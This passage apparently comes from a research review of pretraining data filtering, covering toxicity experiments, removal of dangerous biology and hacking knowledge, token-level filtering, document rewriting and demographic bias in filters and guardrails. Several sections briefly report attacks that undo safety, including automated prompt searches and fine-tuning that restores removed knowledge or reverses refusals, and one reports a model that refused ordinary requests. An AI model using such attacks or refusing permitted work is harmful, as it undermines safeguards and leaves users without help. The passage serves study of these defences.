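| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Prompt asking for respect | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |

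Without steering or further training, the model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the one trained without it. After weak steering, its Toxigen score was less than half the other model's. Preference training also worked much better on the 4chan model. Supervised fine-tuning brought the two models to nearly the same level of toxicity.

Steering worked best when 4chan made up 10% of the training data. Above that, the steered models became more toxic again but stayed less toxic than the clean one. Li and colleagues tested 25% only to make sure they had gone past the best amount, and they don't recommend it.

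### How far to trust the 4chan result

Strong steering makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text. It raised the 10% model's average prediction error (the cross-entropy loss) from 2.62 to 3.23, which means the model gave the correct next token only a little over half the probability it had given before. A fair comparison should therefore match models with similar errors, such as the clean model under strong steering (2.88) and the 10% model under medium steering (2.85). On Toxigen, the 10% model still did far better, scoring 8.2 against the clean model's 19.8. On RealToxicityPrompts, it did slightly worse, scoring 14.3 against 13.3, so the benefit on that test is doubtful, at least at that steering strength.

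The models trained on more 4chan data were also trained on more text in total, up to 25.7 billion tokens compared with 20.1 billion for the clean model. This was sensible, because replacing C4 with 4chan would have left those models with less clean text. After equal amounts of training, Li and colleagues' models scored between 31.2% and 32.8% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but they didn't report the same comparison for steering. Guessing on MMLU scores about 25%, so results this close to chance are weak evidence about whether toxic data harms general ability.

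I think the experiment lacks a comparison with a model trained on the same amount of extra text from a polite forum. 4chan is abusive, but it is also informal, conversational and full of slang, while C4 consists of filtered web pages. Some of the improvement may have come from training on arguments between people.

4chan is also an extreme source. A developer choosing a filter has to consider milder and more ambiguous pages, such as court reports, angry reviews and victims' accounts. Li's experiment started with training data that contained almost nothing toxic and added text that was almost entirely toxic, so it doesn't show whether a developer who already keeps a fair amount of ordinary abuse would gain anything by adding more.

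Perspective API is a further weakness because it labels some neutral text as toxic, and classifiers of this kind flag mentions of some groups too readily. A model could score better on Toxigen just by no longer mentioning those groups, without treating anyone more fairly. The researchers also chose the 10% model for the main comparison because it did best after steering, so luck may have contributed to its lead.

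Only one of the experiments concerns harmful requests. It used an automated attack to search for prompts that would make the models comply with 200 such requests. Without steering, the attack succeeded about 80% of the time on both models. Strong steering cut this to 46% for the clean model and 38.5% for the 10% model, a difference of 15 requests, which could be chance.

*IF-GUIDE* (2025) provides evidence that reducing what a model learns from toxic text can work very well if the developer only wants it to write politely. The method estimates how much each token in the training data contributes to toxic output, then suppresses the effect of the worst tokens during training. Models trained this way were up to ten times less toxic than untreated models, and up to three times less toxic than models given preference training or another standard treatment. These results only cover what the models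 write, and a polite model may still be bad at recognising abuse.

### Removing knowledge of a dangerous subject

O'Brien and colleagues pretrained much larger models, with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. Their stricter filter removed any document containing at least two terms from a blocklist covering dangerous areas of biology. It removed 8.4% of documents from the main part of pretraining and 9.4% from a final phase that used more specialised text. A less strict version sent the flagged documents from the final phase to a classifier, which kept almost half of them.

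The filtered models answered questions about dangerous biology much worse than the unfiltered model. When the researchers scored each answer separately, so that a model couldn't compare the options, the filtered models did no better than chance. On tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading, they did about as well as the unfiltered model. The researchers then trained the models further on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text to see whether an attacker could restore the missing knowledge. The filtered models resisted this training far longer than models with safeguards added after pretraining.

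O'Brien and colleagues showed that a filtered model can lack knowledge of one subject and still be competent in others. Their models had no training in following instructions, so the study doesn't show how a filtered model would respond to a request for help, or whether it could recognise and refuse a dangerous one.

Anthropic ran a similar experiment, filtering material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of pretraining data. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, report that this lowered accuracy on a multiple-choice test of harmful knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model's margin above chance fell by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. Performance did not drop significantly on general knowledge, natural science, prose, code or mathematics, though the mathematics results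 were noisier.

Chen and colleagues also trained the filtered and unfiltered models on the same number of documents, by starting with a larger pool and filtering it down. Longpre's experiment did not control for this. A filter apparently need not reduce general ability much when the subject is narrow and the developer can replace the removed documents with others. Neither condition holds for a toxicity filter that removes 39% of the data, including novels.

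In their experiment, a filter based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best of those they tried at sorting invented documents into harmful and harmless. But when they used it to double-check a smaller classifier's choices, the model trained on the filtered data knew slightly more harmful material than one trained on unfiltered data. They suggest this happened because real web pages differ from the invented documents.

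The results for a much larger model are less encouraging. In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has about three trillion parameters. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data because it planned to publish the weights. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%.

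The released model therefore failed about twice as often, but it was still far more capable than its predecessor, Kimi K3, which solved 33.3%. Removing the material undid only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. One likely reason is that breaking into software draws on the same skills as writing and repairing it, which Moonshot had worked hard to improve. Facts about a particular virus are harder to work out from general ability.

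The timing of Moonshot's cuts may matter too. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its post-training. If so, Moonshot made its cuts after the base model had learned whatever its pretraining data contained about hacking, so the result is weak evidence of what filtering the pretraining data would do.

### Removing tokens instead of documents

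All of these filters remove whole documents, which discards harmless text when only a sentence or two is dangerous. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested filtering individual tokens instead. Their largest model had only 1.8 billion parameters, too few to show dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a harmless substitute. They tried to make a model ignorant of medicine while preserving its knowledge of biology.

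One page in Rathi and Radford's collection describes growing vegetables in water and briefly mentions that the method reduces the risk of salmonella. A document filter has to keep or discard the whole page, whereas a token filter marks only the words about disease and leaves the text about gardening. Rathi and Radford tried both kinds of token filter, one that lets the model read the marked tokens and one that hides them.

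For the same loss of medical ability, token filters reduced biology ability less than document filters did. They could also remove much more medical ability. The largest model trained with hidden tokens predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power, compared with about one thirtieth for a document filter. Both kinds of filter became more effective as the models grew. Models trained with either kind scored close to chance on two collections of medical exam questions and did as well as unfiltered models on subjects outside biology and medicine.

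The method still needs good labels. Rathi and Radford made some labels wrong at random and found that even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by removing far more text, but this lowers performance on everything else. Rathi and Radford also warn that much larger models might learn a dangerous skill from the few passages the filter misses.

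### Refusing questions about an unfamiliar subject

Rathi and Radford then tested refusal directly. They trained chat models to give a one-sentence refusal to common health questions and a normal answer to everyday requests. They then gave the models new questions of both kinds to see whether they would refuse all the health questions and answer everything else.

The model trained with medical tokens hidden refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and did not refuse everyday requests notably more often. The model that had read the medical tokens without learning to predict them did slightly worse than the unfiltered model on health questions. The model trained on filtered documents did worst. It refused everyday requests almost as often as health questions, so it had learned to refuse without learning which requests to refuse.

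This seems to contradict the findings about toxicity, but Rathi and Radford offer an explanation. A model that has never learned medical vocabulary only has to tell unfamiliar words from familiar ones, which is easy. This doesn't work for toxicity, because abusive text consists mostly of words the model has seen many times in harmless contexts. For example, "I saw your daughter walking home from school" could be a neighbour's friendly remark or a stalker's threat, and a model trained without threats would still find words like "daughter" and "school" familiar.

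The researchers tested this explanation by checking whether the models' internal representations could separate text about neurology from text about infectious disease. The filtered models were nearly as good as the unfiltered one at separating medical from non-medical text, but did poorly at telling the two medical fields apart. This fits well with the explanation that the models could detect an unfamiliar subject but couldn't distinguish topics within it.

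The poor result for document filtering may have a related cause, although the experiment doesn't establish it. The pages the filter kept would still contain scattered medical words, such as "salmonella" in the gardening article. The model would then have seen some medical vocabulary without learning much medicine, which would make it harder to tell familiar material from unfamiliar.

This kind of refusal has a serious limitation in a real product. In the experiment, the model was supposed to refuse every health question. But a developer worried about biological weapons wants a model to refuse to help make a disease spread faster and still answer a parent who asks how a vaccine works. Both requests may use vocabulary that the filter has removed. A model that refuses whatever looks unfamiliar would refuse both, without recognising which one is harmful.

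Rathi and Radford acknowledge that filtering is hard to get right when the same information has good and bad uses. They suggest that a company could offer a filtered model to the public and a fully capable one to trusted users. The company could make the second by training the filtered model on the missing material, which would cost much less than training a new model from scratch.

Their explanation also helps clarify the distinction O'Brien and colleagues draw between knowledge, which a filter can remove, and propensities such as rudeness, which are harder to remove. I find the distinction persuasive, but many cases involve both. Recognising a scam aimed at pensioners requires some knowledge of how scams work and a sense of when a friendly message is dishonest. Filtering out descriptions of fraud could keep a model from designing a scam but also leave it unable to warn someone who has received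 one.

### Rewriting harmful documents

A developer can rewrite a harmful document so that it explains the harm, instead of keeping or deleting it. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, did this when training models with 1.7 billion parameters. They scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 and had a language model turn pages scoring 1 to 3 into lessons, conversations and other explanatory text. For pages scoring 4 or 5, they created dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and says why, then turned those dialogues into moral lessons.

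All the models received ordinary safety training after pretraining, and it appeared to work. The model pretrained on unaltered web pages complied with only 1.6% of harmful requests. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems, which have nothing to do with safety, and the figure jumped to 38.8%. They used this weakness to compare different kinds of pretraining data:

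| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded after the mathematics training |
| --- | --- |
| Unaltered web pages | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Safe pages and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals added | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral lessons added | 23.0% |

Training only on the safest pages made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests. Maini and colleagues think that a model which has never seen harmful material doesn't learn how to respond to it. The result supports that view only weakly, because it is a rise of five points in one comparison, and keeping only the safest pages also removes much harmless information. The later improvements are larger, but the last two steps directly taught the model to refuse, so they show the value of that teaching more than the value of exposure to harmful material.

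The same study suggests that teaching a model to refuse needn't make it overcautious. On 300 harmless requests that sounded harmful, the model trained on the full mixture gave more helpful answers than the one trained on ordinary web pages.

Rewriting can lose or change facts. In one example, the original page describes a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, and says that such postcards were popular souvenirs. The rewritten version is a conversation between a parent and a child. Its opening explains that lynching was connected with racism but doesn't mention Duluth or 1920, and it describes the victims hanging from trees, a detail that isn't in the original. A model trained on this version would learn that lynching was wrong but could learn less about what happened.

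Reading about abuse is also different from reading abusive text. If a developer rewrites every threatening letter as a lesson about threatening letters, the model may learn why threats are harmful without learning how people word them. Maini and colleagues measured whether the models complied with harmful requests, so their results don't show whether a model trained on rewritten text would recognise real abusive text.

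O'Brien and colleagues later tested several of these models with their own attacks. The filtered models weren't consistently harder to corrupt through further training than the unfiltered ones, and prompts containing several examples of bad behaviour could still make them behave badly. Removing dangerous biology, by contrast, had a lasting effect, which supports the idea that filtering works better against dangerous knowledge than against bad behaviour.

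Filtering alone has also been insufficient during fine-tuning. *Optimus* (2025) used a classifier to remove toxic conversations from chatbots' training data, but those it missed could still make the chatbots toxic. Adding corrective examples, which the paper calls healing data, worked significantly better. Even this fell short when the classifier was biased or inaccurate, so the paper recommends preference training as well.

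### What has changed since 2025

Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of Li's experiment with a larger model. A replication would be expensive because each mixture of clean and toxic text needs its own model trained from scratch. The most useful version would compare mild and extreme sources, keep the total amount of text equal, and have both people and software judge the results.

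Related work from 2026 mostly supports combining methods. *Alignment Pretraining* describes its results as consistent with Li's and Maini's. It suggests adding stories of well-behaved AI, putting stories of badly behaved AI in context and filtering out only the most harmful stories. But it studies how models behave as AI systems, so it is weak evidence about recognising insults or threats.

The timing of safety material may matter as well. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) varied the point at which models began to see it. Introducing it at the start, or a fifth of the way through, made models harder to attack in ordinary use after later training on mathematics, the same sort of training that undid the safety of Maini's standard model. A developer who adds the same documents late could therefore get a less robust model.

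*No Safe Dose* (2026) found that removing unsafe pictures from an image generator's training data made it produce fewer of them, with no systematic loss of quality. But later fine-tuning on only safe pictures undid part of the benefit. In one set of models, it raised the share of unsafe output from 16.6% to 25.3% for the generator trained without unsafe pictures, a larger increase than for any of the others. Image generators don't have to judge what users send them, so these results don't show whether a model must see harmful text to recognise it.

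Developers have meanwhile continued to combine filtering with post-training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sensitive personal information and sexual or other unsuitable material from the pretraining data. The developers then trained one copy of the pretrained model for general tasks and another specifically for safety, and combined what the two had learned.

A developer could also heavily filter the main model's training data and train a separate guardrail model to recognise abuse from examples. Some system always has to be exposed to harmful material, since every filter in these experiments relied on a classifier or blocklist built from examples of it. The guardrail could flag the former husband's messages even if the main model didn't recognise them as harmful. But the main model would still have to write the reply, and it couldn't learn from a warning label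 why those messages were frightening or what the woman might need to do next.

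## Which groups are removed by toxicity and content filters

Toxicity filters discard harmless text along with abuse, and some groups lose more of it than others. The clearest evidence is for pages about gay people and pages in African American English, the variety many Black Americans speak. Women lose slightly more than men to filters that target sexual or abusive text. Researchers know less about how these losses change a finished model, because most of the direct measurements come from small models built in 2021.

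### How a filter comes to remove a group

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) traces the best-known blocklist to a search engine that needed to keep rude words out of its suggestions. The list contains slurs and sexual words, including "sex". The researchers who built C4, the collection of web pages used in several of the toxicity experiments above, removed every page containing a listed word. This filter could therefore remove a report on same-sex marriage because the phrase "same-sex marriage" contains "sex".

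Toxicity classifiers can learn from their training examples to flag harmless text that mentions minorities. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) point out in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* that people aim many toxic comments at minorities, so words such as "gay" and "Muslim" appear often in the examples labelled toxic. Suppose 1,000 training comments contain the word "gay" and 600 of them are insults. A classifier that relied on this word alone would score "My gay brother is getting married" at 0.6, and a filter that removes anything scoring above 0.5 would delete it.

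Crowdworkers who label the training examples often don't know African American English and misjudge it as toxic, so the classifier learns to associate features of the dialect with toxicity. Language detectors can remove more of the dialect. C4's builders kept only pages that a detector rated as at least 99% likely to be English, and sentences such as "he running" can lower a page's score because their grammar differs from that of most English web pages.

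Filters have even more trouble with reclaimed slurs, which people use for their own group, because a web page seldom states who wrote it. Members of a group also disagree about such words. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026) concludes that automated moderation doesn't capture these disagreements.

### What the C4 blocklist removed

Dodge's team compared C4 with a copy made without the blocklist. The blocklist removed about 30 million of 395 million pages, which held 21% of the text. The removed pages were on average more than three times as long as the pages that stayed, perhaps because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word.

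The team sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 clusters by topic. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. Among the identity words the team checked, those for sexual orientation were the most likely to be filtered out. The team read 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" and 50 that mentioned "gay", and judged 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages to be neither offensive nor sexual.

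The blocklist removed 42% of pages that a classifier labelled African American English and 32% of those it labelled Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of pages in White-aligned English. But the classifier was trained on tweets and makes many mistakes on web pages. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) asked three native speakers of African American English to check pages the classifier had picked out of C4. They found features of the dialect in 45% of the pages where the classifier's confidence was lowest, but in only 23% of those where it was highest. Many of the other pages were lists of search terms and rappers' names. Some of the removed pages labelled African American English may therefore be junk pages about music rather than writing by speakers of the dialect.

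C4 contained little African American English even before the blocklist, so the blocklist isn't the main cause. By the same classifier's count, the blocklist reduced the share of pages in the dialect from about one in 900 to one in 1,300. Deas and colleagues suggest that the choice of sources may matter more than the filters, because ordinary conversation in the dialect is rarely available online.

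Of 16 newer filters for language, toxicity and quality tested on another web collection, 13 were more likely to remove African American English than White mainstream English. The test used only pages that the same classifier had labelled with at least 80% confidence. In C4, the native speakers had found African American English in fewer than a third of such pages. The result agrees in direction with older research on toxicity classifiers, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

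### Mentions of women and men

Stranisci and Hardmeier studied the people mentioned in texts rather than the people who wrote them. They first surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that recent ones give few details about filtering. For example, the reports on GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3 don't describe any filter for harmful text, so outsiders can't check whom any such filters remove.

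They then ran seven published filters on samples from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Software found the names of people in the text and matched them to Wikidata, a public database that records people's gender and birthplace. "Post-colonial" here covers people from formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans. The table gives the percentage of mentions that each filter removed:

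| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sexual-word list (the one used for C4) | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Slur list (Hatebase) | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Profanity Check | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Perspective API | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1 | 17.2 | 12.7 | 11.2 |
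| Similarity to pages shared on Reddit | 44.6 | 42.6 | 33.1 | 33.4 |

The filters that target harmful text generally removed mentions of women more often than mentions of men, but they removed few mentions of anyone. The word lists are also crude, because the slur list's most frequent matches included "married to", and the sexual-word list's included "dick", which is also a man's first name.

Some of the gap comes from text about pornography. Among Western women, the harm filters removed pornographic actors more often than any other occupation, although this wasn't one of the group's five most common occupations in the unfiltered text. A developer might remove such pages on purpose, but doing so still slightly reduces women's share of the remaining text.

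The quality filters in the last two rows of the table, which discard pages that don't resemble a chosen standard of good writing, removed a larger share of the mentions of men than of women. This complicates the conclusion that filtering makes women scarcer. Women accounted for 21.5% of all mentions before filtering. The sexual-word list alone would reduce that to 21.2%, while the filter based on Reddit links would raise it to 24.7%. Stranisci and Hardmeier set this result aside because the quality filters kept most of the text that the other filters had flagged, so the men's losses weren't a side effect of removing harm. That is a fair reason when judging toxicity filters, but a model learns from whatever is left after every filter has run. If one of them is a quality filter, women's share of mentions could grow even as the number of mentions of women fell by a third.

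### An audit of filters and guardrails

The June 2026 audit by Stranisci and colleagues reported much larger differences. It tested four filters and three guardrails on sentences from Common Crawl that mentioned a gender or a region of origin. The guardrails were Llama Guard 3, from Meta; Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba; and MD-Judge, an academic model. These are the percentages of sentences that each system flagged, with "cisgender" meaning people who aren't transgender:

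| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women | Central American |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sexual-word list | 48.5 | 76.8 | 47.3 | 61.4 | 99.3 |
| Slur list (Hatebase) | 5.7 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0.2 |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 23.0 | 20.5 | 23.5 | 25.5 | 8.1 |
| HateBERT | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Llama Guard | 21.5 | 38.1 | 19.4 | 30.1 | 95.9 |
| MD-Judge | 33.0 | 48.1 | 31.3 | 43.3 | 65.9 |
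| Qwen3Guard | 43.6 | 68.3 | 42.1 | 56.5 | 98.7 |

The sexual-word list and all three guardrails flagged transgender people and women more often than their comparison groups. The other three filters showed little of this pattern, and the slur list flagged transgender people slightly less often. So even on the audit's figures, whether these groups are flagged disproportionately depends heavily on which filter a developer chooses.

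### What the audit's percentages measure

According to the audit's methods section, the team calculated the table's group rates on 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged, so the table doesn't show that the sexual-word list removes half of everything written about cisgender people. In the earlier study, which used the same August 2024 release of Common Crawl, that list removed fewer than 5% of mentions in every group. The difference comes largely from how the audit chose its sentences.

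Rates calculated only on flagged sentences can mislead. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 sentences about each of two groups. A sexual-word list flags 30 sentences about each group, and a slur list flags another 30 about the first group only. The sexual-word list then accounts for 50% of the flagged sentences about the first group and 100% of those about the second. It looks biased against the second group, although it flagged both groups equally often and the two lists together removed twice as many sentences about the first.

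The published figures don't quite fit the description either. If every sentence had been flagged by at least one filter, the four filters' rates for any group would add up to at least 100%. The rates for cisgender mentions add up to only 77%, so either some unflagged sentences were included or the rates contain an error. The audit's totals are also inconsistent. Its 72,659 flagged and 257,210 unflagged sentences add up to 329,869, but it gives the combined set as 308,308.

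The guardrails' rates have the same problem. Among sentences that no filter had flagged, each guardrail marked only 1.5% to 4.2% as unsafe, far below the rates in the table. The guardrails also tended to flag the same sentences as the sexual-word list. If more of the selected transgender mentions came from pornography, the guardrails would flag more of them even if the word "transgender" itself had no effect. The gap may well be real, since it appears in systems from several developers, but the audit doesn't measure how much more often the guardrails flag an ordinary mention of a transgender person.

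The near-total flagging of Central American mentions needs particular caution because many of the sentences could come from a handful of websites. The audit doesn't report how many sentences this group contained, only that all 17 world regions together had 9,975. The slur list's rate of 0.2% implies at least 400, because a single flagged sentence in a smaller group would produce a higher rate. But one pornographic site that labels its videos by nationality could supply hundreds of nearly identical lines. The audit's confidence intervals for the group rates are calculated as if each sentence were independent, so they are too narrow if many came from the same pages.

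About 99% of the sentences about Central Americans must have contained a word on the list. Neutral reports on Guatemalan elections or Honduran coffee would not match the list that often. The set most likely consisted mainly of sexual text, so the result is weak evidence of how the systems treat other writing about Central Americans.

Stranisci and colleagues also asked two linguistics students to judge 500 sentences. The students would have kept 88.5% of the sentences flagged by filters and 91.3% of those flagged by guardrails. The team chose many of the sentences because the systems disagreed on them, so these percentages aren't error rates for flagged text in general. The students also judged single sentences, while a document filter judges the whole page.

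The two students gave the same answer for 85% of the sentences. But most of their answers were "keep", so two people answering at random in the same proportions would have agreed about 72% of the time. Their judgements show that the systems make some plain mistakes, such as when Dolma's classifier flagged a description of how doctors examine warts, but can't establish what transgender people, sex workers or Central Americans would want developers to remove. The researchers acknowledge that two annotators can't represent the range of opinion.

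The students' reasons for keeping sentences also suggest that overflagging isn't only a problem for minorities. They wanted to keep 76 sentences for their practical information, 54 for their political viewpoints, 37 for their representation of a group, and 22 for the visibility of sex workers.

### Changing only the group

A better test of bias keeps the sentence the same and changes only the group it mentions. Wang and Song (2026) did this in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*. They filled in 421 sentence templates with each of seven groups in turn (women, transgender people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants) and asked four current language models whether the resulting sentences were hate speech.

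The models Wang and Song tested evidently had trouble with reclaimed slurs, but they didn't react strongly to a group's name alone. On the full test, GLM-5.3-Flash wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people, compared with at most 3.6% for any other group. Eight of its 13 false alarms about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which the full test included for only some groups. When Wang and Song compared only matching sentences, the model's excess error for Black people fell to 3.6 percentage points. Differences between groups in false alarms largely disappeared for the other models too.

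Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often. Hy4 described "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike, but called the same sentence about transgender people hate speech. Giving the models a definition that listed sex as a protected characteristic didn't close the gap. A filter built on such a model would leave more abuse of women in the training data, which is the opposite of the fault the audit found.

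This experiment doesn't refute the audit, because it tested none of the same guardrails and used artificial sentences, with only 96 harmless templates. Other moderation tools do seem to react to group names. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent five million queries to five commercial services and found that they often relied on words such as "black" to predict hate speech. The services too often flagged text about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people, and replies that challenged hatred. They also missed hatred expressed in coded language, especially when it targeted LGBTQIA+ people.

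### From missing text to a model's behaviour

Stranisci and colleagues did not train a model, so their argument that filtering makes models ignore or stereotype a group depends on other research. The most direct evidence is in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021). They trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on C4 after removing every page above a chosen Perspective API score. The loosest filter kept 85% of the pages and the strictest kept 22%. C4 had already been filtered with the blocklist, so any damage from these filters was in addition to what the blocklist had caused.

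They then measured each model's loss, or average prediction error, on new text. The unfiltered model had nearly the same loss on Wikipedia sentences about actresses (3.414) and male actors (3.412). Filtering raised the loss for both, but more for actresses. Among ethnic groups, sentences about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss before filtering and the largest increase after it. Tweets in African American English already had a higher loss than tweets in White-aligned English (5.53 against 4.77), and filtering widened the gap.

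These Wikipedia sentences were not abusive, so the models had lost some ability to handle ordinary text about these groups. Part of the loss may have come from how little data the strictest filter left, which could hurt less common subjects most regardless of what text was removed. The main comparison doesn't include a model trained on an equally small random sample. Human raters saw little difference in how grammatical, sensible or on-topic the filtered models' writing was.

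Loss can also hide a serious bias. Welbl and colleagues prove this for software that discards a model's finished drafts. If the software lets through at least a fraction ε of the drafts of any given text, it can raise the loss per token on a text of *n* tokens by no more than:

−ln(ε) / n

Suppose the software blocks 99 out of 100 drafts about actresses. On a text of 100 tokens, the loss per token could rise by at most 4.6 / 100, or about 0.05, even though users would almost never see an actress mentioned. The software can therefore be biased even when the gap in loss is small, though a large gap is still good evidence of bias.

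Xu and colleagues came closer to measuring what a user would notice. They made GPT-2, an early language model, less toxic by training it further on polite comments or by steering or screening its output, rather than by filtering its pretraining data. They then measured perplexity, which expresses a model's uncertainty as a number of equally likely choices for the next token. One steering method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minorities.

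When crowdworkers compared the altered models' writing with the original model's, the altered models were also more likely to go off topic if the prompt was in African American English. In one example, the prompt was a tweet about confronting a man who was disrespecting a woman, and the continuation was about being in heaven. Making one of the methods stronger increased the disadvantage for the dialect. Before any change, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on White-aligned English, and the ratio eventually approached 400.

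Together, the two studies show that filtering can make a small model worse at predicting text by or about some groups, and that other ways of reducing toxicity can make its replies to those groups worse. Neither shows that pretraining filters cause a large current model to give transgender or Central American users worse answers. Larger models are trained on far more text and then go through extensive post-training, which might repair the damage or add to it.

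### Abuse that the filters also remove

Supporters of filtering can reply that text about a group isn't always good for that group. Dodge's team sampled removed pages about lesbian and gay people and found that most were sexual or offensive. A model trained on those pages might learn to associate lesbian and gay people mainly with pornography. Deas and colleagues found that the blocklist removed many pages that stereotyped speakers of African American English, though their annotators barely agreed on which pages did so.

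*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) tested the effect of removing all the toxic sentences, about 3% of the total, from a small training collection. This significantly reduced the models' measured bias and slightly harmed their performance. Removing the same number of harmless sentences harmed performance about as much but reduced bias less, so the extra reduction came from removing toxic text in particular. However, a bias test may not show whether a model knows anything useful about a group.

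The filtered models in the 2021 experiment also produced less toxic text. When Welbl and colleagues gave them the openings of tweets in African American English, human raters scored the toxicity of the continuations at 0.02 on average, down from 0.11 for the unfiltered model. For White-aligned English, the score fell from 0.10 to 0.04. Speakers of African American English might therefore receive less abuse from the filtered models, although these models also understood their dialect less well.

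Keeping every page wouldn't be enough to teach a model how speakers of African American English actually talk. In the filtered version of C4, native speakers judged about half of the texts with features of the dialect unlikely to be by a native speaker. Some came from companies imitating the dialect in advertisements. Transcripts of recorded conversations would teach a model more, and most of the filters that Deas and colleagues tested were more likely to keep them than tweets or song lyrics. But few transcripts are available online, so developers would have to find them. They would also have to involve the speakers in deciding how the transcripts are used.

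## Whether hiding race, sex and other attributes makes a model fairer

Withholding a patient's sex or an applicant's race makes a model fairer when the model reacts to the label itself and little else in the text reveals the trait. But notes and résumés usually contain other clues, and some medical questions have different correct answers for men and women. Some models already treat the groups alike, so hiding the trait doesn't make them fairer.

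### The argument for hiding, and two objections

The case for hiding attributes is that a model can't mark an applicant down for their race, for example, if it never receives that information. The developers of the hiring tool Match Score argue in *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) that race and sex are irrelevant to an accurate hiring decision, and that outcomes are fairest when no stage of the process considers them.

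One objection to hiding a trait such as race or sex is that other words in the record still reveal it. Another, which can apply to the same record, is that some decisions require knowing the trait.

### How a gap survives without the trait

Suppose a hospital treated 200 patients in equally severe pain, 100 from group A and 100 from group B. Its doctors gave a strong painkiller to 80% of group A and 50% of group B. The hospital then deleted each patient's group from its records and trained a model on the remaining data, including which side of the river each patient lived on.

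| | North of the river | South of the river |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Group A | 80 patients, 64 treated | 20 patients, 16 treated |
| Group B | 20 patients, 10 treated | 80 patients, 40 treated |
| Share treated | 74% | 56% |

The model learns that doctors treat 74% of northerners and 56% of southerners. If it recommends the drug at those rates, group A gets it 70.4% of the time (0.8 × 74 + 0.2 × 56) and group B 59.6%. Hiding the group cuts the gap from 30 points to 10.8 but doesn't close it, even though every patient needed the drug equally.

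With two groups of equal size, and a share *q* of each living on its usual side, the gap that remains is:

original gap × (2*q* − 1)²

The gap disappears if *q* is 0.5, because the address then reveals nothing, but 81% of the gap remains if *q* is 0.95. Real records contain many weak clues, which together can reveal as much as a single strong clue.

The result also depends on how the hospital uses the model. If the hospital gives the drug only to patients whose predicted rate is above 60%, every northerner gets it and no southerner does. As a result, 80% of group A and 20% of group B get the drug, a gap twice as large as the doctors' own.

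### Race in nursing notes

In *Write It Like You See It*, Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022) looked for clues to patients' race in nurses' notes from two hospitals, one in Boston and one in New York. They removed words such as "Black", "African-American" and "Caucasian", then trained models to tell whether each of about 58,000 patients had identified as Black or White. The models were all simpler than today's.

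The best model distinguished Black from White patients with an AUC of 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 in New York. The AUC is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen Black patient as more likely to be Black than a randomly chosen White patient, so guessing scores 0.5.

Some of the clues were medical, such as sickle cell disease and asthma, which are more common among Black patients. Others were personal, such as "Baptist" and "kosher". A few may reflect unequal care. "Pale", "reddened" and "bruising" pointed to White patients, possibly because nurses miss these signs on darker skin. Removing the 25 most revealing words for each race lowered the Boston score only to 0.73, so a longer list of banned words wouldn't solve the problem.

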